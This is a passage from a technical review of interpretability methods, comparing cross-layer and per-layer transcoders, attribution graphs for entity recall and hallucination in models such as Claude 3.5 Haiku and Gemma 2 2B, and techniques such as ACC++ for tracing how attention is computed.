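g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

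If a is true and b is false, then e = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Either e or f is 1 whenever a and b differ, and either g or h is 1 whenever c and d differ. The four add up to 2 only if both pairs differ, so i is 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. The second layer depends on the first, so the network can't compute the answer if the connection between them is cut.

A CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without activating any features in the second layer. Eight features in the first layer acted as a lookup table. Four of them each activated on one of the input combinations that make the whole formula true, and wrote the results for both layers at once. A per-layer transcoder trained on the same network did find the second step, with features that read only e, f, g and h.

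The CLT took the shortcut because the sparsity penalty rises less when an already active feature gains a decoder vector than when another feature becomes active. For example, under the penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use, a feature with one decoder vector might have a penalty of tanh(1) ≈ 0.76, leaving out the constant λ. Adding a second vector of equal length multiplies the combined length by √2 and raises the penalty to tanh(1.41) ≈ 0.89. Adding a second feature instead would raise the total to 1.52, so the extra vector adds about a sixth as much as the extra feature.

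The usual interventions might not expose the shortcut. If a researcher suppressed one of the lookup features in the original network, the first layer's output would drop, the real second-layer neuron would receive too little input, and the network would no longer produce the answer. The graph predicts the same result, but for the wrong reason. To find the missing step, the researcher would have to intervene on the connection between the layers, and nothing in the graph suggests that test.

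A lookup table is easy to learn when there are only 16 inputs, but one for language would need far more features. The evidence from real models is more tentative. In a CLT for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while similarly trained per-layer transcoders had about the same number in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers compared the sources of influence on the most likely next token, using memorized texts, hand-made prompts and sentences from the internet. Nearly all the direct contributions came from the first two layers with a CLT, but they were spread fairly evenly across the layers with per-layer transcoders.

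The researchers also compared graphs for one memorized text, the MIT software licence, where "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" leads to "sell". The per-layer graph shows two general mechanisms working together, one that promotes forms of "sell" and one that continues a list of present-tense verbs. The CLT graph shows little beyond a lookup from the words of the licence. They could find no counterpart in it to the verb-list features, even though suppressing those features in the original model changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on a licence they had made up.

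That is good evidence that the CLT missed something the model can use, but it doesn't prove that the per-layer graph is right. Nobody knows the true circuit, and the model may rely on a lookup here. The two sets of transcoders for Gemma also came from different groups, so cross-layer writing may not be the only cause of the difference. Ameisen and colleagues had already given the Copenhagen and Denmark features as an example of how a CLT might hide real steps, and the toy network adds a case in which the hidden step is definitely there.

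### Whether per-layer transcoders are safer

Measurements on the 18-layer model don't show a clear advantage for per-layer transcoders, even though each of their features writes to only one layer and so can't skip the next one. Ameisen and colleagues found broadly similar cosine similarities for per-layer and cross-layer transcoders. Per-layer transcoders had a smaller error one layer after a perturbation, but in the largest versions their errors accumulated slightly faster over several layers.

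Per-layer transcoders can also learn the wrong mechanism within a single layer. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained them on a layer that takes the absolute value of each of its inputs:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

On random data, the transcoder learned these two kinds of feature. Olah then changed the training data so that 5% of it was copies of one point, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder developed a feature for that point, which produced all three outputs at once. The original layer treats every position separately and has no such mechanism. The sparsity penalty again explains the difference, since it is lower for one active feature than for three. How readily these features formed depended on the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the penalty.

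Ordinary training text contains many repeated passages, including software licences. Olah's result suggests that a per-layer transcoder might exaggerate how much a model memorizes. In the licence example, the per-layer graph was the one that showed general mechanisms despite that possible bias, which makes it a little more credible.

As a possible remedy, Olah also trained a transcoder with a penalty for differences between its derivatives and those of the original layer. These derivatives measure how each output responds to a small change in each input. The memorization feature disappeared, but some other features were slightly distorted. He describes the work as very preliminary and doubts that a perfect match would be desirable in a real model, where superposition blurs the derivatives.

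### A check against a known mechanism

Another way to judge a CLT is to use it on a task that researchers have already explained by other means. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* (2025), from the interpretability company Goodfire, does this for GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien had earlier found MLP neurons that jointly promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones.

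The company trained a CLT with 589,824 features, about 79 of which are active on each token. The replacement model's top prediction matched the original's on 59% of tokens. The attribution graph for the 1711 prompt has the broad shape one would hope for, with information flowing from the "11" to the final position and many features in the later layers. The researchers then ran about 100 prompts with different starting years and calculated which end years each of the main features promotes. These are some of the features they examined:

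| Feature | Starting years it responds to | End years it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| 425104 | Nearly all, in much the same way | Above 12, especially above 60 |
| 461858 | 06 to 14 | About 10 to 30 |
| 349410 | 11 only | Around 11 |
| 402486 | Below 27 | Low years |
| 399423 | Odd years | Even years |

The features only partly match the known mechanism. The first feature in the table has the largest edge to 18, one of the likely answers, but its effect depends little on the starting year, and it would promote 62 even after 1790. The second and third look more like entries in a lookup table than a general comparison. The fourth pushes in the wrong direction, although it ranked 14th of 137 features for influence. The last also fires in ordinary text before the second half of a contrast such as "pros and cons". This may be a real discovery, but it has no obvious connection with the task.

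Goodfire concludes that CLTs find relevant and interpretable features with much less manual work than the original study. That seems fair, but the check doesn't show whether the circuit is faithful, because the researchers calculated what each feature contributes to the output without changing any features in the original model to see what happened. They chose all the features from a single prompt, and suggest that combining scores from several prompts might remove distracting features and give a cleaner circuit. If so, some of the distracting features come from tracing one prompt rather than from the CLT.

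### Circuits made from the model's own parts

The most direct way to avoid an unfaithful stand-in is to build the graph from the model's own neurons. Arora and colleagues found a 200-neuron circuit for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B this way. The circuit needs no transcoder, so it has no reconstruction errors or error nodes. They score the neurons with RelP, which runs the original model unchanged but treats attention patterns, normalization and the neurons' nonlinear functions as fixed when it calculates gradients. RelP takes one backward pass, compared with ten for the method they tested it against. It still selects connections using a linear approximation, but they evaluate the finished circuit in the original model.

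They repeated the test on state capitals. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the method selected 257 neurons. They picked 23 that had meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas" and "say Austin". They then multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4. Every group except "state" changed the model's top answer, and the changes fitted the labels. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group led the model to name the capitals of other states.

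The Texas step also appears in a different model, without any learned features. This is among the best evidence against the worry that the intermediate steps in attribution graphs are products of the transcoder. A single neuron also had a large effect across 50 such questions. Arora and colleagues could switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of them by multiplying the neuron's activation by factors between 0 and 2, which don't reverse its sign.

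Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The 23 neurons are only a tenth of the circuit, picked by hand, and some have descriptions that fit the task only loosely, such as "words ending in 'un'" for one in the "say Austin" group.

The two groups also disagree about how neurons compare with transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues found that both kinds of transcoder did substantially better than neurons on their measures of interpretability and graph quality, but they kept only neurons above a certain activation. Arora and colleagues object that this is not the relevant comparison, and would have liked to see the same gradient-based tracing with neurons instead of CLT features.

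A third option is to divide up the model's weights instead of its activations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits each weight matrix of a four-layer model into many simple matrices that add up to the original, apart from a small remainder. The method covers attention as well as MLP layers. The model should need only a few of these simple matrices on any one token, and at each position it needed about 205 of the roughly 10,000 in use.

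Bushnaq and colleagues use a stricter standard of faithfulness than usual. They require that the output stay the same when any combination of unnecessary pieces is removed, wholly or in part. During training, an adversary searches for the combination that does the most damage. The usual test only removes all the unnecessary pieces together. If two pieces push the output in opposite directions by the same amount, removing both changes nothing, so that test would class both as unnecessary, even though removing either one alone would change the output.

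Their decomposition meets this standard only against a weak adversary. When the adversary searched for 20 steps, the divergence between the decomposition's predictions and the original model's was 0.83. It rose to 3.8 after 80 steps and 25.3 after 160. The researchers don't think complete robustness would be desirable, however. When they replaced all the MLP layers, their method lost less accuracy than per-layer or cross-layer transcoders with the same number of active parts, but this advantage disappeared when they trained all the methods towards the same objectives. The model has only 67 million parameters, roughly half as many as GPT-2 small.

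## How the graphs describe entities: recognition and recall

To answer a question about a person or place, a model has to recognise the name and then recall something about that person or place. Most of the evidence from attribution graphs about these steps comes from three case studies: a famous athlete, a city whose state the model has to work out, and a man whose name the model doesn't recognise.

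### Michael Jordan and basketball

The 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", with a probability of 65%. Ameisen and colleagues' graph for this prompt shows two routes to the answer. One starts at "plays" and "sport" and goes through "say a sport" features, which raise the logits of basketball, football and other sports. The other starts at the name and goes through features for discussions of basketball, which raise the "basketball" logit and lower the "football" logit.

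Some invented numbers show how the two routes divide the work:

| Effect on the logit of | Basketball | Football | An unrelated word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route from "sport" | +3 | +3 | 0 |
| Route from the name | +2 | −1 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 2 | 0 |

The logit for "basketball" is 3 higher than the logit for "football", and all of that difference comes from the name. It is 5 higher than the logit for the unrelated word, and 3 of those 5 come from "sport". So whether the name or "sport" matters more depends on which wrong answer we compare with "basketball".

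Suppressing the start of either route had a large effect on "basketball". So did suppressing the basketball features in the middle of the name route, as expected if the model uses them to get from Jordan to his sport. However, attention heads carry some of the name's influence straight to the output, bypassing these features.

The graph shows less clearly how the model recognises Jordan. A feature in layer 1, the first layer with an MLP, already responds to the token pair "Michael Jordan". But the supernode for his name also contains features for "Michael", features for other celebrities, and polysemantic features that fire on both Jordan and unrelated concepts. Part of the signal for basketball may therefore come from what Jordan has in common with other famous people.

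An argument that Ameisen and colleagues make about addition helps explain why a model would need a feature for one particular pair of tokens. A feature's pre-activation is a sum of its inputs. If a feature reads only a first name and a surname, and attention and normalization are the same for every name, then

h(Michael Jordan) + h(Larry Bird) = h(Michael Bird) + h(Larry Jordan)

If both terms on the left are above the feature's threshold, at least one on the right must be too. A general "basketball player" feature therefore can't pick out both Michael Jordan and Larry Bird directly from the tokens without also firing on "Michael Bird" or "Larry Jordan". Features for specific pairs provide the intermediate step it needs. The argument is only suggestive for names, because real attention heads can attend differently to different words.

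Lindsey and colleagues found the same two routes in Claude 3.5 Haiku when they asked it which sport Jordan plays. For both models, though, the prompt had already narrowed the answer to a sport.

### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, by way of Texas, or it could have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data. The graph suggests that it does some of both:

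- "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features.
- "Capital" features activate "say a capital" features.
- The "Texas" and "say a capital" features both activate "say Austin" features, and also raise the "Austin" logit directly.
- "Dallas" features also have direct positive connections to the Austin features, a shortcut that skips Texas.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the two-step route by suppressing each group of features, setting their activations below zero. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "Texas". When they suppressed "say a capital", the model continued with something other than a capital. The model therefore seems to handle the place and the type of answer separately before combining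 them.

Two details of the graph complicate the labels. One of the "Texas" features fires on text about Texas law and government. It works as an ordinary Texas feature on this prompt, but its connection with law might matter more on another. A late feature also fires just before "Austin" and makes that answer less likely. Lindsey and colleagues often see such features and suspect that they regulate the model's confidence, but aren't sure. These features resemble the negative name movers in the IOI circuit, though it is unclear whether they serve the same purpose.

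The prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Oakland is" produces a graph with the same shape as the Dallas prompt's, with California in place of Texas and "say Sacramento" in place of "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues activated the California features from this graph on the Dallas prompt while suppressing the Texas features, and the model answered "Sacramento".

This is hard to explain if the model only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin, since that link wouldn't require the later layers to turn a state into its capital. The same kind of swap worked with places that aren't US states, but the researchers had to activate the new features more strongly. They suggest that these features fit less naturally into a mechanism that normally takes a state as input.

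The swap shows that the model can use the Texas step, but not how much its preference for Austin normally depends on that step. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, "Austin" was still the most likely answer after Arora and colleagues switched off the "Dallas Texas" neurons. The remaining preference for Austin could come from a shortcut like the one in Haiku, or from Texas neurons outside the group.

Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and others note in their joint review that such a graph also can't directly show how models store facts in general.

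### The Texas step in open models

Several groups have rebuilt the method for open models. According to the joint review, they have reproduced many of the original findings, though some pieces were missing and nobody could interpret some parts. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* provides the best numbers on intermediate steps. The researchers wrote 100 questions like the Dallas one, 50 with a US state as the intermediate step and 50 with a country. They graphed each question in Gemma 2 2B using per-layer transcoders, kept only the 40 to 80 most influential nodes, and had a language model sort the features into supernodes.

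The language model found a supernode for the right state or country in 97 of the 100 graphs. The researchers checked the other three by hand. Two contained suitable features that the language model had missed, and one had none. Features for the intermediate place were therefore among the most influential on 99 of the 100 questions.

The language model had the question and Gemma's three most likely answers when it sorted the features, so it could have put loosely related features into a Texas group because that context suggested one. But the researchers also tested the groups by intervention. Setting a group's activations to zero lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling them raised it. Both changes are much milder than pushing features below zero.

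The interventions had the same effects on questions that Gemma got wrong. The model therefore seems to have identified the right state or country on some of these questions, but either did so too weakly or failed at the next step.

The neuron circuit that Arora and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B also has a Texas step, but the steps look less distinct in their list of neurons than in the diagram. The "Dallas" group has two neurons, but one responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. A neuron for places in Texas already carries information about the state, so this model may have no clear boundary between recognising the city and recalling its state.

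### Names that Claude recognises and names it doesn't

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, "Which sport does Michael Batkin play? Answer in one word." The model apologised and replied that it couldn't find a definitive record of a sports figure with that name. When they gave it only "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the markers that set up a conversation between a human and an assistant, it continued with "Pickleball".

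They made a graph for the first word of the apology. One group of features, activated by the topic of sport, pushes the model to name a sport. A stronger route leads to the apology through "can't answer" features, which typically fire when the assistant corrects a user or lacks the information to reply. These get input from two sources:

- features that fire on almost any conversation between a human and an assistant
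- "unknown name" features, which in turn get input from the tokens of Batkin's name and from a general feature for first names

Neither source depends on evidence that Batkin is obscure. Lindsey and colleagues therefore suggest that the model declines to answer by default and treats every name as unfamiliar until something overrides this. The "Pickleball" answer fits this explanation, because without the conversation markers the "can't answer" features would lack their main input.

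When asked the same question about Michael Jordan, the model answered "Basketball", and the "can't answer" features were either off or weaker than on the Batkin prompt. Features for Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features.

Some of the interventions supported this account. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that the researchers could "quite consistently" get the model to say that Batkin plays chess. Suppressing the "known answer" features on the Jordan prompt sometimes produced answers such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

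Other results were less convincing. Activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline to answer about Jordan. The interventions also generally had to be much stronger than the features' normal activations. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

### Why explaining one prompt took two

An attribution graph normally contains only features that are active on the prompt. This is a problem when a feature matters because it is off. Suppose a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of zero and gets these inputs:

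| Input from | Batkin prompt | Jordan prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation features | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| "Unknown name" features | +1.0 | 0 |
| "Known answer" features | 0 | −2.5 |
| Pre-activation | 3.0 | −0.5 |

On the Jordan prompt the feature is off, so the graph has no node for it and no edge for the −2.5 that turned it off. The "known answer" features may be missing too, because the pruning algorithm ranks features by their influence on the output, and the most important effect of these features is on a node that isn't in the graph. A reader would see how Jordan leads to basketball, but not why the model answered at all.

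A researcher who knows which inactive feature to examine can easily calculate the missing edges, because the feature's pre-activation is still a sum of inputs. Finding that feature is hard, since inactive features in the CLT for Haiku outnumber active ones by more than 100,000 to one on an average token.

Lindsey and colleagues solved this by comparing pairs of prompts, one with a known name and one with an unknown name, and looking at features active on at least one of the two. They found the "can't answer" features on the Batkin prompt and could then trace what suppressed them on the Jordan prompt. Their explanation of why Haiku answers one question therefore depended on a second question, chosen to differ in the relevant way.

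Choosing a contrasting prompt requires a guess about what matters, which gives up part of what makes attribution graphs attractive. Someone who had paired Jordan with Babe Ruth would probably have learned about basketball and baseball and never noticed the default. Ameisen and colleagues expect contrasting pairs to be important in many future analyses, but would also like a method that doesn't need them. One idea is to switch off active features one at a time and see which inactive ones come on. In the example above, removing the "known answer" features would raise the "can't answer" feature's pre-activation from −0.5 to 2.0, turning it on.

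Looking at connections over many texts instead of one doesn't necessarily help. Many of the fixed weights V are accidents that connect features which never fire together, so Ameisen and colleagues adjust each weight by how often and how strongly the two features fire at the same time:

adjusted weight(i→j) = V(i→j) · E[aᵢ · aⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

Here E is the average over many tokens, and aᵢ and aⱼ are the activations of the source and target features. If a "known answer" feature always turns off a "can't answer" feature, at least one of the two activations is always zero. Their product and the adjusted weight are then also zero, however strongly negative V is. The adjustment therefore removes a connection that always suppresses its target, along with the accidental connections.

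### When a familiar name produces a false answer

The account of known and unknown names suggests how some hallucinations, or made-up answers, might arise. A familiar name could activate the "known answer" features, and these could suppress the "can't answer" features even when the model doesn't know the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this by asking Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Karpathy did not write. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan prompt were weakly active and suppressed the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features. When the researchers substantially inhibited the "known answer" and "known entity" features, the "can't answer" features strengthened and the model eventually declined to answer.

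For comparison, the researchers asked the same question about Josh Batson, who co-wrote their paper. Haiku replied that it couldn't confidently name a paper by him. None of the "known answer" features they had identified were active. When they activated these features, the model made up an answer, and the effect grew as they increased the activation.

This is better evidence than another graph of the Jordan prompt would be, because the features came from a question about sport and had the expected effects on questions about academic papers. But it involves only two researchers' names. The features were also only weakly active on the Karpathy prompt, so it isn't clear that their normal activation was enough to make the model answer.

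In its summary, Anthropic attributes such mistakes to cases in which Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. That doesn't quite fit this example, since Haiku chose a famous deep learning paper and so evidently knew that Karpathy works in that field. It seems to have lacked a signal that it didn't know the particular fact requested. Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether the mechanism reflects any deeper knowledge of what the model knows, or is just a guess based on how familiar the name is.

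*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), which predates the work on Haiku, provides independent evidence for part of this mechanism. It used SAEs to find features for known and unknown entities in Gemma 2 2B. The features came from the base model but also worked in the chat model. Strengthening the "unknown entity" feature made the chat model refuse to answer almost 100% of the time for every type of entity tested. In one example, it refused to answer a question about a well-known basketball player. Editing the model's weights to remove this feature's direction made refusals much less common.

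Strengthening the "known entity" feature only slightly reduced refusals, although in one example it produced a made-up answer. Haiku showed almost the opposite pattern. Activating its "known answer" features readily produced false answers, but activating "unknown name" features didn't make it refuse to answer about Jordan. It is hard to say why the results differed, because the models, features and intervention strengths all differed too. Still, both groups, using different methods, found that a model's internal signal for familiar names affects whether it answers.

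### What averaging over names would keep

The IOI circuit provides little evidence about recognition or recall because its prompts use common first names, such as Mary and John, that don't refer to anyone in particular. A template about famous people or places could cover these steps, but averaging would affect the three cases differently.

For Jordan, the natural template is "Fact: [athlete] plays the sport of", pairing each athlete with one from another sport. Swapping the athlete leaves "plays" and "sport" unchanged, so the "say a sport" route would score close to zero on every prompt and be left out of the averaged circuit. The average would probably keep the attention heads that carry information from the name to the last word. It would keep basketball features only if enough of the athletes played basketball.

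Suppose the template for the Dallas prompt covers 50 cities, one in each US state. If swapping the "Texas" features lowers the right answer by 1.5 logits on the Dallas prompt and has no effect on the others, their average score is 1.5/50 = 0.03. A "say a capital" feature that contributes only 0.5 logits on every prompt averages 0.5. The averaged circuit would keep the "say a capital" feature and drop the state features, even though every prompt uses a state as an intermediate step. It would also drop the shortcuts from cities to capitals, for the same reason. Arora and colleagues could switch most of their 50 answers with a single neuron, which belongs to the "say a capital" group and is the kind of component that averaging would keep.

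A circuit made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks would avoid this problem if the same components map Dallas to Texas and Oakland to California. Those components would score well on every prompt, but their average scores wouldn't show that they were identifying states. An attribution graph shows the state, but only for the city in its prompt.

With known and unknown names, a template method has a real advantage, because its scores compare two runs and so can pick up a part that matters by being off. Suppose that a "can't answer" feature has an activation of 0 on the Jordan prompt and 4 on the Batkin prompt, and that each unit of activation lowers the lead of "Basketball" over the apology by 0.5 logits. Using the formula for edge attribution patching, the feature's score on the Jordan prompt is

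(0 − 4) · (−0.5) = 2

The feature scores 2 logits because its silence adds that much to the lead, whereas a standard attribution graph would omit the feature. If the researchers also ran the pair in reverse, with Batkin as the original and the same measure of the lead, the feature would score −2 and its average would be zero. To keep the scores from cancelling, they would have to average known and unknown names separately, or measure each prompt by the answer the model actually gave.

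Even then, someone would have to decide which group Karpathy belongs in. Haiku recognises his name but lacks the information to answer the question, so averaging over either group would obscure the conflict that produced the false answer.

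## How roles are assigned, and why attention must be explained

To finish the sentence about Mary and John, GPT-2 small has to choose between two names that both appear in the text. Most of that choice happens in attention. Certain heads at the final "to" attend to "Mary" and copy her name. If Mary had been the giver, they would have attended to "John" instead. A standard attribution graph takes attention patterns as given, so it can show that the answer came from the word "Mary", but not why the heads attended to that word.

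In the invented example used earlier, a head places 0.6 of its attention on "Mary", which gives an edge of 2 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6 into a "say Mary" feature. If Mary gives John the drink instead, the head places 0.6 of its attention on "John", and the graph has an edge of 0.6 into a "say John" feature. This part of the two graphs differs only in the names. Whatever the model computed about giver and recipient is contained in the attention weight of 0.6, and neither graph explains how that weight was produced.

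### Where fixed attention hides the answer

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes several failures of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from "Sally" features on the first mention of the name to the "Sally" output. This shows that the model said "Sally" because it attended to the earlier "Sally", but not why it attended to that word rather than the others in the text.

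Multiple-choice questions cause the same problem. Asked when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, Haiku answers "B". The graph traces this answer back to the letter B in the list of options. It shows that the model copied a letter, but not how the model identified the right option.

The gap matters less for the Dallas prompt, where most of the interesting computation turns one concept into another. It matters a lot when the model has to select one of several candidates already in the text, as in most questions about who did what.

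### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

A head's attention score, before the softmax, depends on the residual stream at two positions: the one attending (the query side) and the one it may attend to (the key side). Kamath and colleagues write each of these streams as a sum of features, plus a constant b and an error ε, and multiply out the product:

x = Σᵢ aᵢ vᵢ + b + ε

score(t,s) = xₜᵀ W_QK xₛ = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ (vᵢᵀ W_QK vⱼ) + terms containing b or ε

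Here i indexes the features active at the query position t, and j indexes those active at the key position s. The a's are the features' activations, and the v's are their vectors. Each term is one feature pair's contribution to the score, and the terms add up to it exactly. Kamath and colleagues call this QK attribution.

Suppose a feature at the second "Aunt" has an activation of 2, a "name of an aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally" has an activation of 3, and the product in brackets is 0.5. The pair contributes 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. If every other token scores 3 lower than "Sally", the softmax gives "Sally" about 20 times as much attention as each of them.

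To use this in a graph, researchers also need to know which heads carry each edge. That is hard in a graph made with transcoders, because an edge may span many layers and the number of possible paths through heads grows exponentially with the distance. Kamath and colleagues therefore build a different kind of graph. They train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and draw edges only between neighbouring layers, so that no path passes through more than one head. The contribution of head h to an edge, which they call its head loading, is

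loading(h) = aₛ · aₜ · A_h(t,s) · (vₜ · W_OV(h) vₛ)

where A_h is the head's attention pattern. A reader can take an edge, find the heads with the largest loadings, and then look up the pairs of features that explain why those heads attended where they did.

The drawback is that the MLP layers become opaque again. Transcoders had made the steps through these layers linear, and without them the edges through the layers may hold only for the prompt being studied. Kamath and colleagues tried two alternatives: features for the output of each attention layer, and a replacement for the attention layers themselves. Both accumulated more error from layer to layer, until error nodes dominated the graphs.

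### What the pairs of features explained

For the second "Aunt", a small set of heads carried the edges from "Sally". Their scores came from two kinds of interaction, one favouring any name and the other favouring names of aunts and uncles. An earlier set of heads had marked "Sally" as the name of an aunt or uncle. Those heads attended from "Sally" back to "Aunt" because first-name features on the query side interacted with features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr." on the key side.

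The researchers changed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature only where the chosen heads used it to compute attention, and did not change the information those heads copied. When they removed the feature there, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. But they had to intervene on 3% to 10% of the model's heads. They suspect that other heads compensate, since holding the other heads' attention fixed more than halved the number needed.

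One attention score can also have several independent causes. When the aunt is called Mary Sue and the text ends after "Aunt Mary", features for "Mary" interact with features for "the token after Mary". Separately, aunt-and-uncle features on one side interact with aunt-and-uncle features on the other. Mixed pairs, such as "Mary" with the aunt-and-uncle features, contribute little. Kamath and colleagues call even this account a dramatic oversimplification, because the heads also generally tend to attend to names.

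On the multiple-choice question, "correct answer" features on the key side drew the heads' attention. Part of this effect came from the constant on the query side, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context, and more so when the text requires a choice between options. When the researchers weakened the "correct answer" features on option B and strengthened them on A or C, the model's answer shifted. How the model identified 1945 as correct remains unclear, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

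Haiku's answers about the colour of a banana are an instructive case for role assignment. It answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In the graph for yellow, features on "banana" lead to a feature for plausible properties, while in the graph for red they lead to a feature for discordant statements. The "banana" features differ slightly between the two prompts, but not in a way that explains the opposite results.

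One set of heads, the concordance heads, carried the edge for yellow, and another set, the discordance heads, carried it for red. Pairing banana with yellow raised the attention of the concordance heads and lowered that of the discordance heads, and pairing it with red did the opposite. When the researchers strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" one on the query side of these heads in the yellow prompt, the answer flipped to "No". The same heads seemed to distinguish correct sums, such as 18 + 5 = 23, from incorrect ones, such as 18 + 6 = 23. A graph that adds up all the heads between two features would not show this mechanism, even if every feature had a perfect label.

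None of these cases involves a giver and a recipient. Kamath and colleagues mention earlier work that calculated QK attributions for the main IOI heads, but that work used the hand-made circuit to identify the heads. They list the binding of entities to their properties as a topic for future work.

### The costs of explaining attention

Each head has a score for every pair of positions, and each score is a sum over pairs of features. With 200 active features at each position, one score has 40,000 terms before counting the constant and the error. Kamath and colleagues rank the terms by size and describe the method as "somewhat brute force".

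A token's score also doesn't determine attention by itself, because the softmax compares scores across positions. A pair of features that adds 3 to every token's score has no effect on where the head attends, and a head may attend to "Mary" mostly because something lowered the score of "John". The method calculates these negative terms, but researchers have to find the important ones by hand. Many recent models also use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on their positions. As a result, some information about word order affects the score without ever being in the residual stream.

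Several groups have tried to make the problem smaller:

- *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains GPT-2 further so that its heads attend to far fewer positions. To account for 90% of the attribution, the resulting model needed on average 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than the original. In one example, five heads carried an edge instead of more than forty. But the graphs then explain the retrained model.
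- Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, look for a few low-dimensional, interpretable parts of the space in which a head compares queries with keys. Some of these parts represent which things in a text belong together.
- The OpenMOSS team's graphs with attention nodes rest on a stand-in for the attention layers as well as the MLP layers, which Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* calls a Complete Replacement Model.

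### ACC++: tracing attention in the original model

Franco and colleagues' method, ACC++ (ACC stands for attention-causal communication), uses only the model's own weights and its activations from one run on one prompt. It needs no transcoders or other source of learned features, no corrupted prompt and no patching. For each head that attends strongly to a token, it looks for a small set of signals without which the head would not have attended to that token.

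The method starts by splitting the head's QK matrix with a singular value decomposition, a standard way of writing a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W_QK = Σₖ σₖ uₖ vₖᵀ

score(t,s) = Σₖ (xₜ · uₖ) σₖ (vₖ · xₛ)

Each part pairs a direction u on the query side with a direction v on the key side, and σ is the part's strength. The part raises the score when the stream at t points along u and the stream at s points along v. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 such parts.

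In ACC++, a candidate signal is what one earlier component (a head, an MLP layer or the token embedding) wrote to the residual stream along one singular direction. A head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small has about 118 earlier components and 64 directions, which gives roughly 7,500 candidates. Their contributions add up exactly to the attention score.

ACC++ ranks the candidates by their effect on attention after the softmax, averaging gradients over steps between zero scores and the actual ones. It then removes the highest-ranked candidates one at a time, recalculating attention after each removal, until attention to the chosen token falls below a threshold. An invented example with three tokens and three candidates shows why the softmax matters:

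| Candidate | Added to the score of "Mary" | Of "John" | Of "store" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 0.5 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Total | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The head places 0.88 of its attention on "Mary". Removing A reduces this to 0.55, and removing C as well reduces it to 0.33. This is below the threshold of 0.5, so the method stops and reports A and C. C matters mainly because it lowers the score of "John". B adds three times as much to the score of "Mary" as C does, but it raises the scores of all three tokens equally, so it doesn't affect how the head divides its attention among them.

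A head counts as attending strongly to a token if it gives that token at least k/d of its attention, where d is the number of tokens the head could attend to. For IOI, Franco and colleagues set k to 2.5, so the threshold is 2.5 times the average share. At the last word of the 14-token Mary and John sentence, it is 2.5/14 ≈ 0.18. The method runs once for signals on the query side and once for signals on the key side.

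To build a circuit, ACC++ begins with the components that act directly on the answer's logit and works backwards. Whenever a signal comes from another attention head, the method traces what made that head attend where it did. On IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits average 85 nodes and 154 edges, compared with 205 and 639 for an earlier version that used a linear approximation to the softmax. In Gemma 2 2B, the number of edges fell from 7,086 to 215.

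By construction, removing the reported signals lowers the head's attention to the chosen token, but it may not change the model's answer, particularly if the model has backup heads. On IOI, Franco and colleagues found that removing these signals changed performance more than removing random ones, although it altered the residual stream only slightly.

### Name order in GPT-2 small, wording in Pythia

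Since ACC++ produces a separate circuit for every prompt, researchers can measure how much the circuits differ. Franco and colleagues describe each circuit as a set of pairs, each consisting of an edge and the singular direction it uses. The Jaccard distance between two circuits is the share of their combined pairs that they don't have in common:

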